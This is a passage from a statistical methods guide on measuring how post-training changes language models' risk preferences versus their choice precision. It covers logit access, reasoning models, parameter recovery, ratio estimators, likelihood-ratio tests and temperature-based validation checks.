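The first token may also differ from the answer a model would give in its own words. A study cited in *Bits or permutations?* found that when the two disagree, the written answer is less sensitive to the order of the options. *SCOPE* (2025) cites a similar result. It is therefore worth having the model write out some of its answers and comparing them with the logits.

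For commercial models, the choice depends on the interface. In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster could obtain first-token log-probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but they report that the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces offered none. This seems too broad for OpenAI, since users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, although other GPT-5 models returned an error stating that reasoning models do not support them.

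The available settings can differ even between models from the same company. A user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted a temperature setting but not a request for log-probabilities. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin got an error when requesting log-probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash through an OpenAI-compatible interface, and a reply confirmed that this interface did not support them. Recent Claude models reject any temperature other than the default.

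OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page warns that supported settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. An analyst should therefore send a test request to the exact model under study, with reasoning turned off if possible, and check that the response contains log-probabilities. In one test in the GPT-5.2 thread, GPT-5.1 accepted a request but returned no log-probabilities because a second setting was missing.

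Even when an interface returns log-probabilities, they may not be the ones used for sampling. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims that OpenAI computed them separately and hid the values for tokens outside the top 20. If so, the log-probabilities returned for a very consistent model could omit its less likely answer. A simple check is to compare the reported probabilities with a few hundred sampled answers to a question on which the model is nearly indifferent.

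### Models that reason before answering

If a model writes out its reasoning first, most of the randomness may arise before the final answer. The probability of choosing A is then an average over all the lines of reasoning c that the model could produce:

P(A) = Σ_c P(c) × P(A given c)

Suppose 70% of the model's lines of reasoning lead to A and 30% to B, and by the end of each one the model is 99.9% certain of its answer. It chooses A about 70% of the time, a log-odds gap of 0.85. An analyst who read the final logits after a single line of reasoning would find a gap of 6.9 or −6.9, and averaging these gaps over many lines would give about 2.8, which is also wrong. To get 0.85, the analyst has to average the probabilities over lines of reasoning before taking the log-odds. The gaps for the two orders of the options can be averaged after that.

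The decoding temperature τ also stops acting as a simple divisor. For example, a model might have three possible lines of reasoning, one leading to A with probability 0.4 and two leading to B with probability 0.3 each. At τ = 1 it chooses B 60% of the time. If τ acted on the choice between the three lines as it does on single tokens, the model would choose A 47% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 61% at τ = 0.25. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 would therefore reverse the majority choice, which cannot happen with a one-token answer. In a real model, τ acts on every token of the reasoning, so its effect on the choice is harder to predict.

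Reasoning can also change the estimated preferences. Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The logit scale rose in all four, from 0.039 to 0.182 for Llama 3.1 8B but only from 0.249 to 0.260 for Gemma 2 9B. Estimated risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. Position bias became stronger in all four and changed direction in one, so swapping the order of the options is still necessary.

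Comparing a base model that answers directly with a post-trained model that reasons first mixes the effect of training with the effect of reasoning. The comparison is cleaner if both models can answer in one token. An analyst who wants to know how the post-trained model behaves when it reasons can sample complete answers, but the fitted k then describes the whole process of reasoning and answering, not the logit scale.

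### Testing the design with simulated answers

Before collecting any data, the analyst can check whether the design would recover preferences that are already known. This is called parameter recovery, and for a comparison of two versions it could work as follows:

1. Fix the questions, the order of the options and the number of answers, exactly as in the planned experiment.
2. Choose a plausible preference and two precisions, one for each version, using pilot estimates if possible.
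3. Calculate the choice probabilities for each version and draw random answers from them.
4. Fit both sets of answers with the same code, bounds and starting values as for the real data.
5. Repeat this at least several hundred times, with different preferences and precisions.
6. Compare the estimates with the true values, and check how strongly the estimates of preference and precision correlate.

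The true preference is the same in both versions, so any average difference between their fitted preferences is bias from the method. The analyst should then repeat the exercise with a real change in preference to see whether the design would detect it. If the experiment will use logits, the simulation should add realistic errors to the gaps instead of drawing answers.

The simulated parameter values should be realistic in combination as well as individually. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* takes each set of values from a single participant's fit, which preserves any relationship between the parameters. For each model, it simulates the same experiment 100 times with each of 100 such combinations, giving 10,000 sets of answers.

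Olschewski and colleagues used parameter recovery to compare three sets of 60 questions about gains-only gambles. The first set was random. The second, which other researchers had often used, excluded pairs in which one gamble dominated the other and pairs with very different expected values. The third contained only pairs for which the preferred gamble changed somewhere between α = 0.2 and α = 2.8, where α is the exponent on payoffs. The team simulated agents with α = 0.8 or 1.2 who chose the better gamble about 80% of the time, and repeated each simulation 10,000 times.

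| Set of questions | Average error in α | Share of estimates of α wrong by more than 0.2 | Average error in k | Average overestimate of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 72% | 447% | over 400% |
| No dominance | 21% | 42% | 168% | over 100% |
| Switching | 12% | 17% | 76% | about 40% |

An error of more than 0.2 in the wrong direction is enough to make a risk-averse agent look risk seeking, or the reverse. With random questions, this happened in roughly 35% of the simulations. The switching set did much better. However, a standard ten-row list from earlier research, repeated six times, came close to it on a measure of how well the questions distinguish between parameter values, scoring 172 to the switching set's 191.

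Even the best question set measured k poorly and overestimated it. The overestimate shrinks as the number of answers grows, so an analyst who collected fewer answers from one version could see a difference in precision that does not exist. The estimates of α and k also had a correlation of about −0.7, which reflects the same trade-off as the one between r and k under CRRA utility.

Rescaling the utilities reduced this correlation. The most successful method for the switching set divided each utility difference by a measure of the spread of the two gambles' utilities. It cut the average error in k from 76% to 24% and left the error in α at 12%. The other three methods that Olschewski and colleagues tried also made k more accurate, but they made α less accurate. Some of these methods depend on the full set of questions, which is one more reason to give both versions the same set.

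Asking more questions also reduced the error. With 180 switching questions, the average error in α was about 5%. The error in k was about 40% without rescaling and 14% with it, and reducing it to 5% took about 900 choices. With a fixed total of 60 answers, asking 60 different questions gave estimates at least as good as asking 15 questions four times each, even for k. An analyst who can collect only a limited number of answers should therefore add new questions near the indifference point before repeating old ones.

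These error rates may not apply to a post-trained language model. The simulated agents were much less consistent than such a model can be, and Olschewski and colleagues fitted the same choice model that had generated the answers, starting the fit from the true values. At very high precision, most of the switching questions would get the same answer every time, because few questions in the wide range from 0.2 to 2.8 would fall close to the language model's indifference point.

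## Fitting both versions and testing for a preference change

Once both versions have answered the same questions, an ordinary regression can separate the precision k from the preference. The analyst then has to decide whether chance or flaws in the choice model could explain the difference between the two fitted preferences.

### The ratio estimator

As before, the log-odds gap on a menu under mean-risk utility is kΔμ − kbΔR, a weighted sum of the return difference and the risk difference:

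gap = c₁Δμ + c₂ΔR

Buchanan and Foster estimate the return slope c₁ and the risk slope c₂ by least squares, with one data point per menu. Since c₁ equals k and c₂ equals −kb,

k = c₁ and b = −c₂/c₁

If post-training multiplies every gap by the same factor, it multiplies both slopes by that factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The fitted b therefore stays the same, and only k changes.

In the earlier two-menu example, training moved the gaps from 1 and −1 to 3 and −3. With the return and risk differences of those menus, the slopes for the new version have to satisfy

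2c₁ + 100c₂ = 3 and c₁ + 200c₂ = −3

The solution is c₁ = 3 and c₂ = −0.03, so k = 3 and b = 0.03/3 = 0.01, which is the true value. The fits with k fixed at 1 gave b = −0.01, 0.02 or 0.0125, depending on the menus.

With more than two menus, usually no pair of slopes reproduces every gap exactly, so the analyst uses least squares to find the closest fit. The regression needs no constant if each gap is already an average over both orders of the options.

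For sampled answers, the analyst replaces least squares with logistic regression. If a menu received n valid answers, of which Y chose option A, and the formula predicts a probability p for A, the slopes should maximise

Σ [Y ln p + (n − Y) ln(1 − p)]

summed over all menus. This is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted formula gives to the observed answers (up to a constant). Buchanan and Foster add a constant to the log-odds for the average advantage of the label A. They leave out answers that name neither option and report their frequency separately.

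An analyst can also estimate b directly by writing the gap as k(Δμ − bΔR). *Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity* (Helveston, Feit and Michalek, 2018) uses this form for consumer choices, where each ratio is the amount of money a buyer would pay for a feature. This form fits the data exactly as well as the version with two slopes, but it lets an analyst more easily give two data sets the same b and different values of k, which the test below requires.

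### When the return slope is close to zero

Dividing by c₁ causes trouble if the language model hardly responds to returns. The usual standard error for b comes from the delta method, which treats the ratio as a straight line near the estimate:

SE(b) ≈ (1/k) × √(Var(c₂) + b² Var(c₁) + 2b Cov(c₁, c₂))

The factor 1/k means that more sampled answers are needed when precision is low. Buchanan and Foster's formula implies that a standard error of 0.001 on menus 1 and 2 requires about 110 sampled answers per menu at k = 1 and about 8,900 at k = 0.1.

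With too few answers, the standard error of b becomes misleading. Suppose k is 0.3, the analyst collects 100 answers per menu, and the estimates happen to equal the true values. The return slope is then 0.3 with a standard error of 0.15, barely distinguishable from zero. The delta method gives a 95% interval for b from 0.004 to 0.016. That interval looks informative, but b could be many times larger if the true return slope were only a little above zero.

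Fieller's method, a standard alternative, avoids the division. For each candidate value of b, the analyst calculates c₂ + b × c₁, which would be zero if the candidate were correct and the slopes were exact. The interval contains every candidate for which this sum differs from zero by at most 1.96 times its standard error. In the example, it runs from 0.0007 to 0.15. If the return slope is not significantly different from zero, the interval is unbounded and the data barely constrain b.

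A negative return slope makes b meaningless as a measure of risk aversion. With c₁ = −0.1 and c₂ = −0.001, the formula gives b = −0.01, which normally means a taste for risk. But this model avoids risk, because its risk slope is negative, and it also avoids returns. Sampling error alone could produce slopes like these in a version whose choices are close to random.

The two versions may therefore need different safeguards. A base model with low precision may have a return slope too close to zero, while its post-trained version may choose so consistently that its answers are separated.

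### Estimates for twelve language models

Buchanan and Foster applied both estimators to twelve language models that answered without reasoning first. For the seven open-weight models, they read the logits on 680 menus in both orders and used least squares. For the five proprietary models, they used 400 menus in both orders, collected 20 answers to each and fitted a logistic regression. The table gives their estimates and the results of two invariance tests, on which a perfect score is 1.

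| Model | k | b | Identical options | Added option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.011 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.005 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.008 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
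| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

These language models differ much more in how consistently they choose (k) than in how they trade return against risk (b). The largest k is about 38 times the smallest, while the largest b is less than four times the smallest.

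All twelve are post-trained models. Buchanan and Foster do not compare any of them with its base version, so the estimates do not show how ordinary post-training changes k or b. (They did fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B towards chosen values of b, which is a different exercise.)

The standard errors for the open-weight models are tiny, at most 0.0004 for b. Logits have no sampling error, so these standard errors reflect how far the gaps scatter around the mean-risk formula. Buchanan and Foster treat that scatter as a sign of where the formula is wrong. The scatter does not include the effect of asking the questions differently.

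That effect can be far larger. Buchanan and Foster repeated the estimation with two other wordings: a compact list of the figures and a paraphrase of the original. The table shows four of the seven open-weight models.

| Model | k, original | k, compact | k, paraphrase | b, original | b, compact | b, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 1.161 | 1.467 | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
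| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.326 | 0.186 | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.115 | 0.111 | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

On the original wording, Ministral 3 8B is the most risk averse of the twelve models, but on either of the other wordings its b is below Gemma 4 31B's. Llama 3.1 8B goes from strongly risk averse to almost neutral. Ministral and Llama have the lowest precision of the seven open-weight models and by far the largest swings in b, as expected for a ratio with a small denominator.

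An analyst who compares two versions on a single wording could mistake sensitivity to wording for an effect of training. If b falls from 0.009 to 0.006 after post-training, the analyst should check whether it also falls on other wordings, and whether changing the wording within one version changes b as much.

### Assuming one precision for all menus

The regression assumes that k is the same on every menu. The last two columns of the table of twelve models give some reason to doubt this.

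In the test with identical options, A and B were the same portfolio, so each label should have received half the probability. The score is twice the less likely label's share of the combined probability on A and B. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, so the less likely label's share was under 5% on average. This bias toward one label varies from menu to menu, so a single constant in a logistic regression can leave some of it in the estimates.

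The other test is more relevant to k. Buchanan and Foster measured the gap between two portfolios, added a third that was worse than both, and measured the gap again. Under the logistic choice rule the gap should stay the same, a property that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The score is

2/(1 + exp(|change in gap|))

so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a change of about 1.1. No model came close to passing on every menu, and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122.

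The models' rankings were much more stable. Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models preferred it. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, appeared in fewer than 5% of the relevant triples for every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku (14%). Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of preference is fairly stable but its intensity depends on the menu.

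A fitted k therefore describes the menus that produced it and may not apply to menus with three options or a different range of returns. Differences in k between menus can also distort the estimate of b. Suppose training leaves the gap on menu 1 at 1 but doubles the gap on menu 2 from −1 to −2. A model with b = 0.01 would produce these gaps if k were 1 on menu 1 and 2 on menu 2. But the regression has only one k and gives k = 1.33 and b = 0.0125, so risk aversion appears to rise by a quarter.

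The analyst cannot detect this error with only two menus, because two slopes always fit two gaps perfectly. With more menus, the analyst can split them into those where the old version's gap was small and those where it was large, then estimate the ratio of new to old precision in each group. If the ratios differ substantially, training has not multiplied all the gaps by the same factor, and the analyst should check whether b also differs between the groups.

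Invariance scores depend on precision, so a lower score after post-training would not prove that a model had become less coherent. On the test with an added option, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.644 and Qwen 3 14B scored 0.322. If every menu shifted by the same amount, these scores would correspond to changes in the gap of 0.74 and 1.65. Dividing by each model's k gives nearly equal shifts of 2.4 and 2.6 in units of utility, so the larger model's score is lower mainly because its k is twice as high. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score, but the same calculation gives it a shift of 4.2, more than double the 1.8 for Gemma 4 31B, which has the worst score.

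### A test for equal preferences

Researchers who study consumer and travel choices have long had to compare groups that may differ in how consistently they choose. Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999) explain in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* that researchers cannot separate the scale of the utilities from the size of the noise with one data set, but can estimate the ratio of the scales with two. They advise researchers to rule out a difference in noise alone before treating a difference in fitted parameters as real.

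Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test for this in 1993. Chrzan and Orme (2019), in *Statistical Testing*, set out the procedure, which for two versions of a language model works as follows:

1. Fit each version separately and record the log-likelihoods, LL_old and LL_new.
2. Fit both versions together with the same preferences, but let one version's gaps be larger than the other's by a free factor. Record the log-likelihood, LL_shared.
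3. Calculate −2 × [LL_shared − (LL_old + LL_new)].

The statistic is close to zero if a common factor explains the whole difference between the versions. The analyst compares it with a chi-squared distribution, which describes how large the statistic would be by chance if both versions had the same preferences.

That distribution depends on the degrees of freedom, which is how many fewer parameters the joint fit has than the separate fits. With K slopes per version, the separate fits have 2K parameters. The joint fit has K shared slopes and one relative scale, or K + 1 parameters, so the test has 2K − (K + 1) = K − 1 degrees of freedom. For the mean-risk formula, K is 2, so the test has one degree of freedom. The separate fits estimate k and b for each version, and the joint fit estimates two values of k and one b.

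Chrzan and Orme instead give K + 1 degrees of freedom, which would be three here, but the parameter count gives one. Using three would raise the 5% threshold from 3.84 to 7.81.

Two possible outcomes of training show how the test works. The old version has gaps of 1 and −1 on menus 1 and 2, and each version gives 100 answers per menu at exactly the expected rates.

| New gaps | New k | New b | Statistic for equal preferences | p, 1 degree of freedom | p, 3 degrees of freedom |
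|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 3 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and −2 | 1 | 0.015 | 7.76 | 0.005 | 0.051 |

In the top row, training has tripled both gaps, and the joint fit reproduces them exactly. In the bottom row, the gap has shrunk on one menu and grown on the other, which no common factor can produce. The joint fit gives a b of about 0.013 and fits both versions worse. With the correct degrees of freedom, the analyst rejects equal preferences, but with three degrees of freedom the same data would narrowly miss significance at the usual 5% level.

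If the fits include a constant for position bias, the joint fit should estimate that constant freely for each version. The separate fits then have six parameters and the joint fit has five, so the test still has one degree of freedom. Forcing the constants to grow in proportion to k would make a change in position bias look like a change in preference.

If the data do not reject equal preferences, the analyst then tests for equal precision by fitting both versions with the same preferences and the same k. The test statistic is −2 × (LL_same − LL_shared), with one degree of freedom. For the gaps of 3 and −3, it is about 40, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise in precision.

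If the test rejects equal preferences, Chrzan and Orme stop there, because the procedure cannot then also establish a difference in scale. In the bottom row of the table, k is the weight on return, which has not changed. But the analyst could equally describe the same choices by writing the utility as aμ − R. The precision would then be the weight on risk, which has risen from 0.01 to 0.015. Once the trade-off has moved, the change in precision depends on which feature the analyst uses as the unit, so it is clearer to report the change in the gaps themselves.

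A p-value above 0.05 does not show that preferences stayed the same. In the example where k rises from 1 to 3, with 100 answers to each menu, the 95% interval for the difference in b is about ±0.0025 wide on each side, a quarter of b. The analyst should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, and report this interval.

### Many answers to few menus

The likelihood-ratio test assumes that the choice formula is correct for each version. Helveston and colleagues simulated markets in which buyers also responded to features missing from the fitted model, such as a car's styling. When the data contained many choices from only a few sets of products, the test could falsely reject equal preferences. More purchases do not average out the effect of styling if the same cars appear in every choice.

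Choice questions for a language model can have the same problem. Each menu may contain a quirk, such as a round number that one version favors, that affects every answer to that menu. The test statistic grows in proportion to the number of answers, so with thousands of answers to ten menus, even a slight misfit will look like a significant change in preference.

It helps to treat the menu as the unit of evidence. The analyst draws menus at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, keeping each menu's two orders and both versions' results together, and then fits b for each version. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a distribution for the change in b. If quirks of individual menus produced the original difference, the distribution will be wide. This method also works for logits, which have no sampling error and therefore no natural likelihood. It needs at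 least dozens of menus. Because it cannot detect a quirk they all share, the analyst should repeat it across wordings.

Helveston and colleagues also found the opposite error. If similar distortions affect both data sets, the test may show no difference even though both estimates are wrong. A wording that makes both versions sound equally cautious could cause this. The conclusion that nothing changed might still be correct, but neither b would be a good guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

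Comparing a whole series of checkpoints also raises the risk of false positives. Chrzan and Orme calculate that ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one. They recommend the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and compares each with 0.05 × rank / number of tests. The analyst finds the highest rank whose p-value is below its threshold, then accepts that result and every result with a lower p-value as significant. With 45 tests, the threshold is 0.0011 for the lowest p-value and 0.0022 for the next.

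### Other ways to fit the data

For one-token answers and mean-risk utility, the ratio estimator is probably the best starting point. Other methods help when the noise enters differently, the utility is curved, or there are many conditions with little data in each.

**Random-parameter models** put the noise in the preference. On a menu where an agent with b = t would be indifferent, Apesteguia and Ballester's version with logistic noise gives log-odds of m(t − b) for the riskier option, where a higher m means risk aversion varies less from choice to choice. The additive model gives kΔR(t − b). The two models therefore predict different effects when the stakes change. Doubling both Δμ and ΔR leaves t the same, so the log-odds double under the additive model but stay the same under the random-parameter model.

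An analyst can include such pairs of menus and see which prediction is closer to the observed choices. A random-parameter model makes most sense when the data combine several wordings or sampled lines of reasoning. It also needs some probability of a random answer, as in the model that Andersson and colleagues fitted to the Danish data, because otherwise a single choice of a dominated portfolio would give the data zero likelihood.

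With CRRA utility, utility differences shrink at high r. Normalising utilities within each menu offsets this. Nathaniel Wilcox's contextual utility model, for example, divides each difference by the gap between the utilities of the best and worst payoffs on the menu. Certainty equivalents address the same problem by converting each gamble into the certain amount that the agent values equally, so that the noise is in units of money.

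The table shows both applied to the earlier choice between a certain $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with 10% probability and $1 otherwise. Each entry is the value of the gamble minus the value of the $5.

| r | CRRA utility | Normalised within the menu | Certainty equivalent, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 0.03 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | −1.12 | −0.08 | −2.20 |
| 2 | −0.70 | −0.71 | −3.89 |
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −3.97 |

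Unlike the unadjusted difference, the other two keep falling as r rises, so a logistic rule based on either predicts that a more risk-averse agent will make fewer risky choices on this question. Apesteguia and Ballester show that contextual utility does not solve the problem in general when gambles have more than three possible outcomes. Its normalisation also changes whenever the best or worst payoff changes, so both versions need to be tested on the same menus.

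Certainty equivalents also allow a comparison without k. The analyst offers one gamble against a series of certain amounts and finds the amount at which the log-odds gap crosses zero. If the gap in favour of the gamble is 2 against a certain $20 and −2 against $30, the crossing is at about $25. If training triples the gaps to 6 and −6, the crossing stays at about $25. The method works well with logits and requires no assumption about the shape of utility, but each gamble needs its own series of questions.

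**Hierarchical Bayesian fits** help when there are many wordings or scenarios and few answers to each. The model estimates a separate preference for each wording and assumes these preferences come from a common distribution, so the estimates for wordings with little data also use information from the rest. The software produces thousands of draws, each a plausible set of parameter values given the data. Chrzan and Orme explain how to compare groups by including group membership in the model and counting draws. If b is higher for the new version in 92% of the draws, the estimated probability that risk aversion rose is 92%.

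If the hierarchy lets only the preferences differ between versions, a change in precision will again appear as a change in preference. *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* proposes Bayesian estimation for a model in which the scale of the errors can depend on characteristics of the decision-maker. In a before-and-after comparison, the version would be such a characteristic. The analyst should also try several priors, especially for the post-trained version, since a prior can determine the estimate when the answers are separated.

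### What to report

Readers can judge a claimed change in preference only if they can see what happened to the randomness. A report on the two versions should include:

- **k beside every preference estimate.** Give both values for each version, with the units of utility and the decoding temperature. A table that lists only b or λ leaves out half of the fit.
- **The joint uncertainty.** Separate standard errors do not show how far a higher k could offset a lower b. The correlation between the estimates or a plot of their joint confidence region does. If k is close to zero or the answers are separated, give the range of preferences that the data allow.
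- **Raw choice rates for every menu.** With these, other researchers can refit the data with a different choice model. Include both orders of the options, the number of answers, and the log-odds gaps if available.
- **The comparison itself.** Give the interval for the change in preference, the test statistic with its degrees of freedom, and the results for each wording.

For the pure rescaling in the two-menu example, with 100 answers per menu, the core of the report would fit in a small table, with standard errors in brackets.

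| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| k | 1.0 (0.17) | 3.0 (0.35) |
| b | 0.010 (0.0011) | 0.010 (0.0007) |
| Correlation between k and b | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Riskier option chosen, menu 1 | 73% | 95% |
| Riskier option chosen, menu 2 | 27% | 5% |

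## Checking the method against changes of known kind

Parameter recovery uses simulated answers, so it tests a method only when the choice formula is exactly right. Real language models depart from the formula in places. To see how much this matters, an analyst can change a real model in a known way and refit the formula to its answers. If the analyst changes only the randomness of the answers, any shift in the fitted preference is an error. The analyst can also train the model towards a chosen preference and check whether the method detects it.

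### Changing only the temperature

Sampling one-token answers from one checkpoint at several decoding temperatures is a pure rescaling, because τ divides every log-odds gap. Buchanan and Foster suggest it as a robustness check, which could work as follows:

1. Take one open-weight checkpoint, with reasoning turned off, and ask it the full set of questions in both orders.
2. Sample one-token answers at several temperatures, such as 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25.
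3. Fit the answers from each temperature separately, using the same code as for the real comparison.
4. Check that b is the same at every temperature and that k × τ is constant.

The table shows the expected results for menus 1 and 2 from the earlier examples, where k = 1 and b = 0.01 at τ = 1. The ratio estimator passes. The unsound method keeps k at 1, and its error depends on the menus.

| τ | k, ratio estimator | b, ratio estimator | b, k fixed, menu 1 only | b, k fixed, menu 2 only | b, k fixed, both menus |
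|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.010 | −0.020 | 0.025 | 0.013 |

With both menus, the error is small enough for sampling noise to hide it. The ratio estimator's standard error for b is between 0.0007 and 0.0019 at 100 answers per menu, depending on the temperature, and at most 0.0006 at 1,000 answers.

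The most useful temperatures reproduce the difference in precision between the two versions. If training raised k from 0.3 to 0.9, the analyst can sample the old version at τ = 1 and τ = 1/3. Any shift in b between these temperatures estimates the error that this much lost randomness causes. Repeating the check with fresh answers shows how often the test for equal preferences gives a false positive, which should be about 5% of the time.

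A least-squares fit to the logits always passes the temperature check, because dividing every gap by τ divides both slopes by τ. Logistic regression on sampled answers can fail, even though it estimates k freely. Suppose a third menu has a return difference of 5 and a risk difference of 100. The formula implies a gap of 4 at τ = 1, but the model's gap is 2. With equal numbers of answers to the three menus, logistic regression gives b = 0.0117 at τ = 1 and b = 0.0100 at τ = 0.25. Near-certain choices have little weight in logistic regression, so the third menu hardly affects the estimate at the lower temperature.

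Post-training that sharpened every choice equally would produce the same false change. One remedy is to sample the more precise version at a higher temperature, so that both versions have the same k and the menus have similar weights in both fits. When the model writes more than one token, however, the temperature can only be raised so far. In a study of demand for nappies, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports erratic and nonsensical responses at temperatures above 1.8. An analyst with the logits can avoid this problem by dividing the logit gaps by the temperature τ and simulating the answers.

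Truncated sampling can also spoil the check. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) notes that disabling top-p and top-k leaves the full distribution in place, but Wang and colleagues sampled at τ = 0.7 with top-p at 0.9. If A and B have all the probability, an option with an 82% chance at τ = 1 has a 90% chance at τ = 0.7, and top-p then discards the other option. Any choice more lopsided than 82/18 at τ = 1 would therefore look certain.

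Several tokens can also stand for one answer. Suppose one token for A has a probability of 50% and two tokens for B have 25% each. The model chooses A 50% of the time at τ = 1 but 67% of the time at τ = 0.5. Counting only one token per label avoids this shift.

### Limits of the temperature check

Post-training can sharpen some choices more than others and change position bias separately from preferences, whereas temperature τ divides everything by the same number. A method can therefore pass the temperature check and still make errors when sharpening is uneven. In an earlier example, doubling the gap on only one of two menus raised the fitted b from 0.010 to 0.0125.

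The check is also inexact for models that reason before answering, because changing τ can reverse their majority choice, as in the earlier example with three lines of reasoning. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the temperature token by token differs from sharpening the distribution over whole outputs.

For a reasoning model, a shift in the fitted preference is not necessarily an estimator error. To test the estimator on a pure rescaling, the analyst can estimate the log-odds on each question from many complete answers at τ = 1, multiply them all by the same factor, and draw simulated answers from the result. The change is a pure rescaling however the model produced the original answers, and it preserves the model's real departures from the formula.

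### Published temperature comparisons

*Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted a Thurstonian model, a random-utility model with normal noise, to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at several temperatures. The fitted average utilities correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. This supports stable relative preferences, but correlation is unaffected by scale, so it would still have been 1 if lower temperature had tripled every fitted utility.

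*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct compare 15 countries on six traits in five contexts. The rankings at temperatures from 0 to 0.8 were nearly the same as at temperature 1, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.976. However, the number of significant differences between contexts rose from 22 out of 60 at temperature 1 to between 25 and 31 at lower temperatures. We would expect this if less randomness makes small differences in preference easier to detect. An analyst who counted significant results could mistake the increase for greater sensitivity to context.

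A change in temperature does not always produce a detectable change in precision. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) fitted a sensitivity parameter equivalent to k for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each handling insurance claims and betting on urns with partly unknown contents. The data supported an effect of temperature in only two of the four combinations of model and task.

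Helzner's simulations also show why a stable preference estimate can be misleading. They recovered sensitivity well, but the data barely constrained the estimates of beliefs and utilities. With a design like this, a preference estimate could stay the same across temperatures because the prior determines it. Even a method that returned b = 0.01 for any data would pass the temperature check. The analyst therefore also needs a test in which the preference changes.

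### Training a model towards a chosen risk aversion

Buchanan and Foster provide such a test by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards b = 0.0001, which is close to indifference to risk, and b = 0.0045. The model started at about 0.009, so both targets were less risk averse. For each training menu, they calculated a target for the log-odds gap:

target gap = κ(Δμ − b_target ΔR)

Training penalised the distance between the model's gap and this target. On menu 1, with κ = 1 and b = 0.0045, the target is 2 − 0.45 = 1.55, so the model learns to choose the riskier portfolio about 82% of the time. The target therefore specifies both the preference and the precision. Additional penalties discouraged position bias, answers other than the allowed labels, and changes in the gap when a worse third portfolio was present.

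In the run towards b = 0.0045, Buchanan and Foster anchored κ to the standard deviation of the original model's log-odds gaps. This does not preserve the original precision, because the standard deviation is in log-odds, while κ is in log-odds per unit of utility. For example, if the utility differences had a standard deviation of 18, a model with k = 0.039 would have gaps with a standard deviation of 0.7. Using 0.7 as κ would make the model 18 times as precise.

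For b = 0.0001, anchoring made the training signal too small for 16-bit arithmetic, so they set κ to 1 instead. The table compares the fitted values before and after training, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Original model | Target b = 0.0045 | Target b = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted b | 0.0091 (0.0004) | 0.00456 (0.000017) | 0.000087 (0.000003) |
| Fitted k | 0.039 (0.002) | 0.719 (0.002) | 1.001 (0.001) |
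| R² | 0.886 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

By Buchanan and Foster's own standard errors, the fitted values are about 3.5 and 4.3 standard errors from their targets. Both targets therefore lie outside the 95% confidence intervals, although Buchanan and Foster state that they lie inside. The differences are small in practical terms, at 0.00006 and 0.000013, compared with a starting value of 0.0091.

Precision rose about 19-fold in the first run and 26-fold in the second, so the experiment also shows what would happen if an analyst ignored the change in k. If the analyst kept k at 0.039 and used only the sample question about portfolios A and B, the fitted b for the model trained towards 0.0045 would be about −0.21. That value would indicate an extreme taste for risk, although the model is still risk averse.

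Since both parameters changed in each run, the experiment does not isolate a change in preference. A cleaner version would train four copies of one checkpoint, one for each combination of two values of b and two values of κ. A sound method should give the same estimate of b for copies that differ only in κ, and the same estimate of κ for copies that differ only in b.

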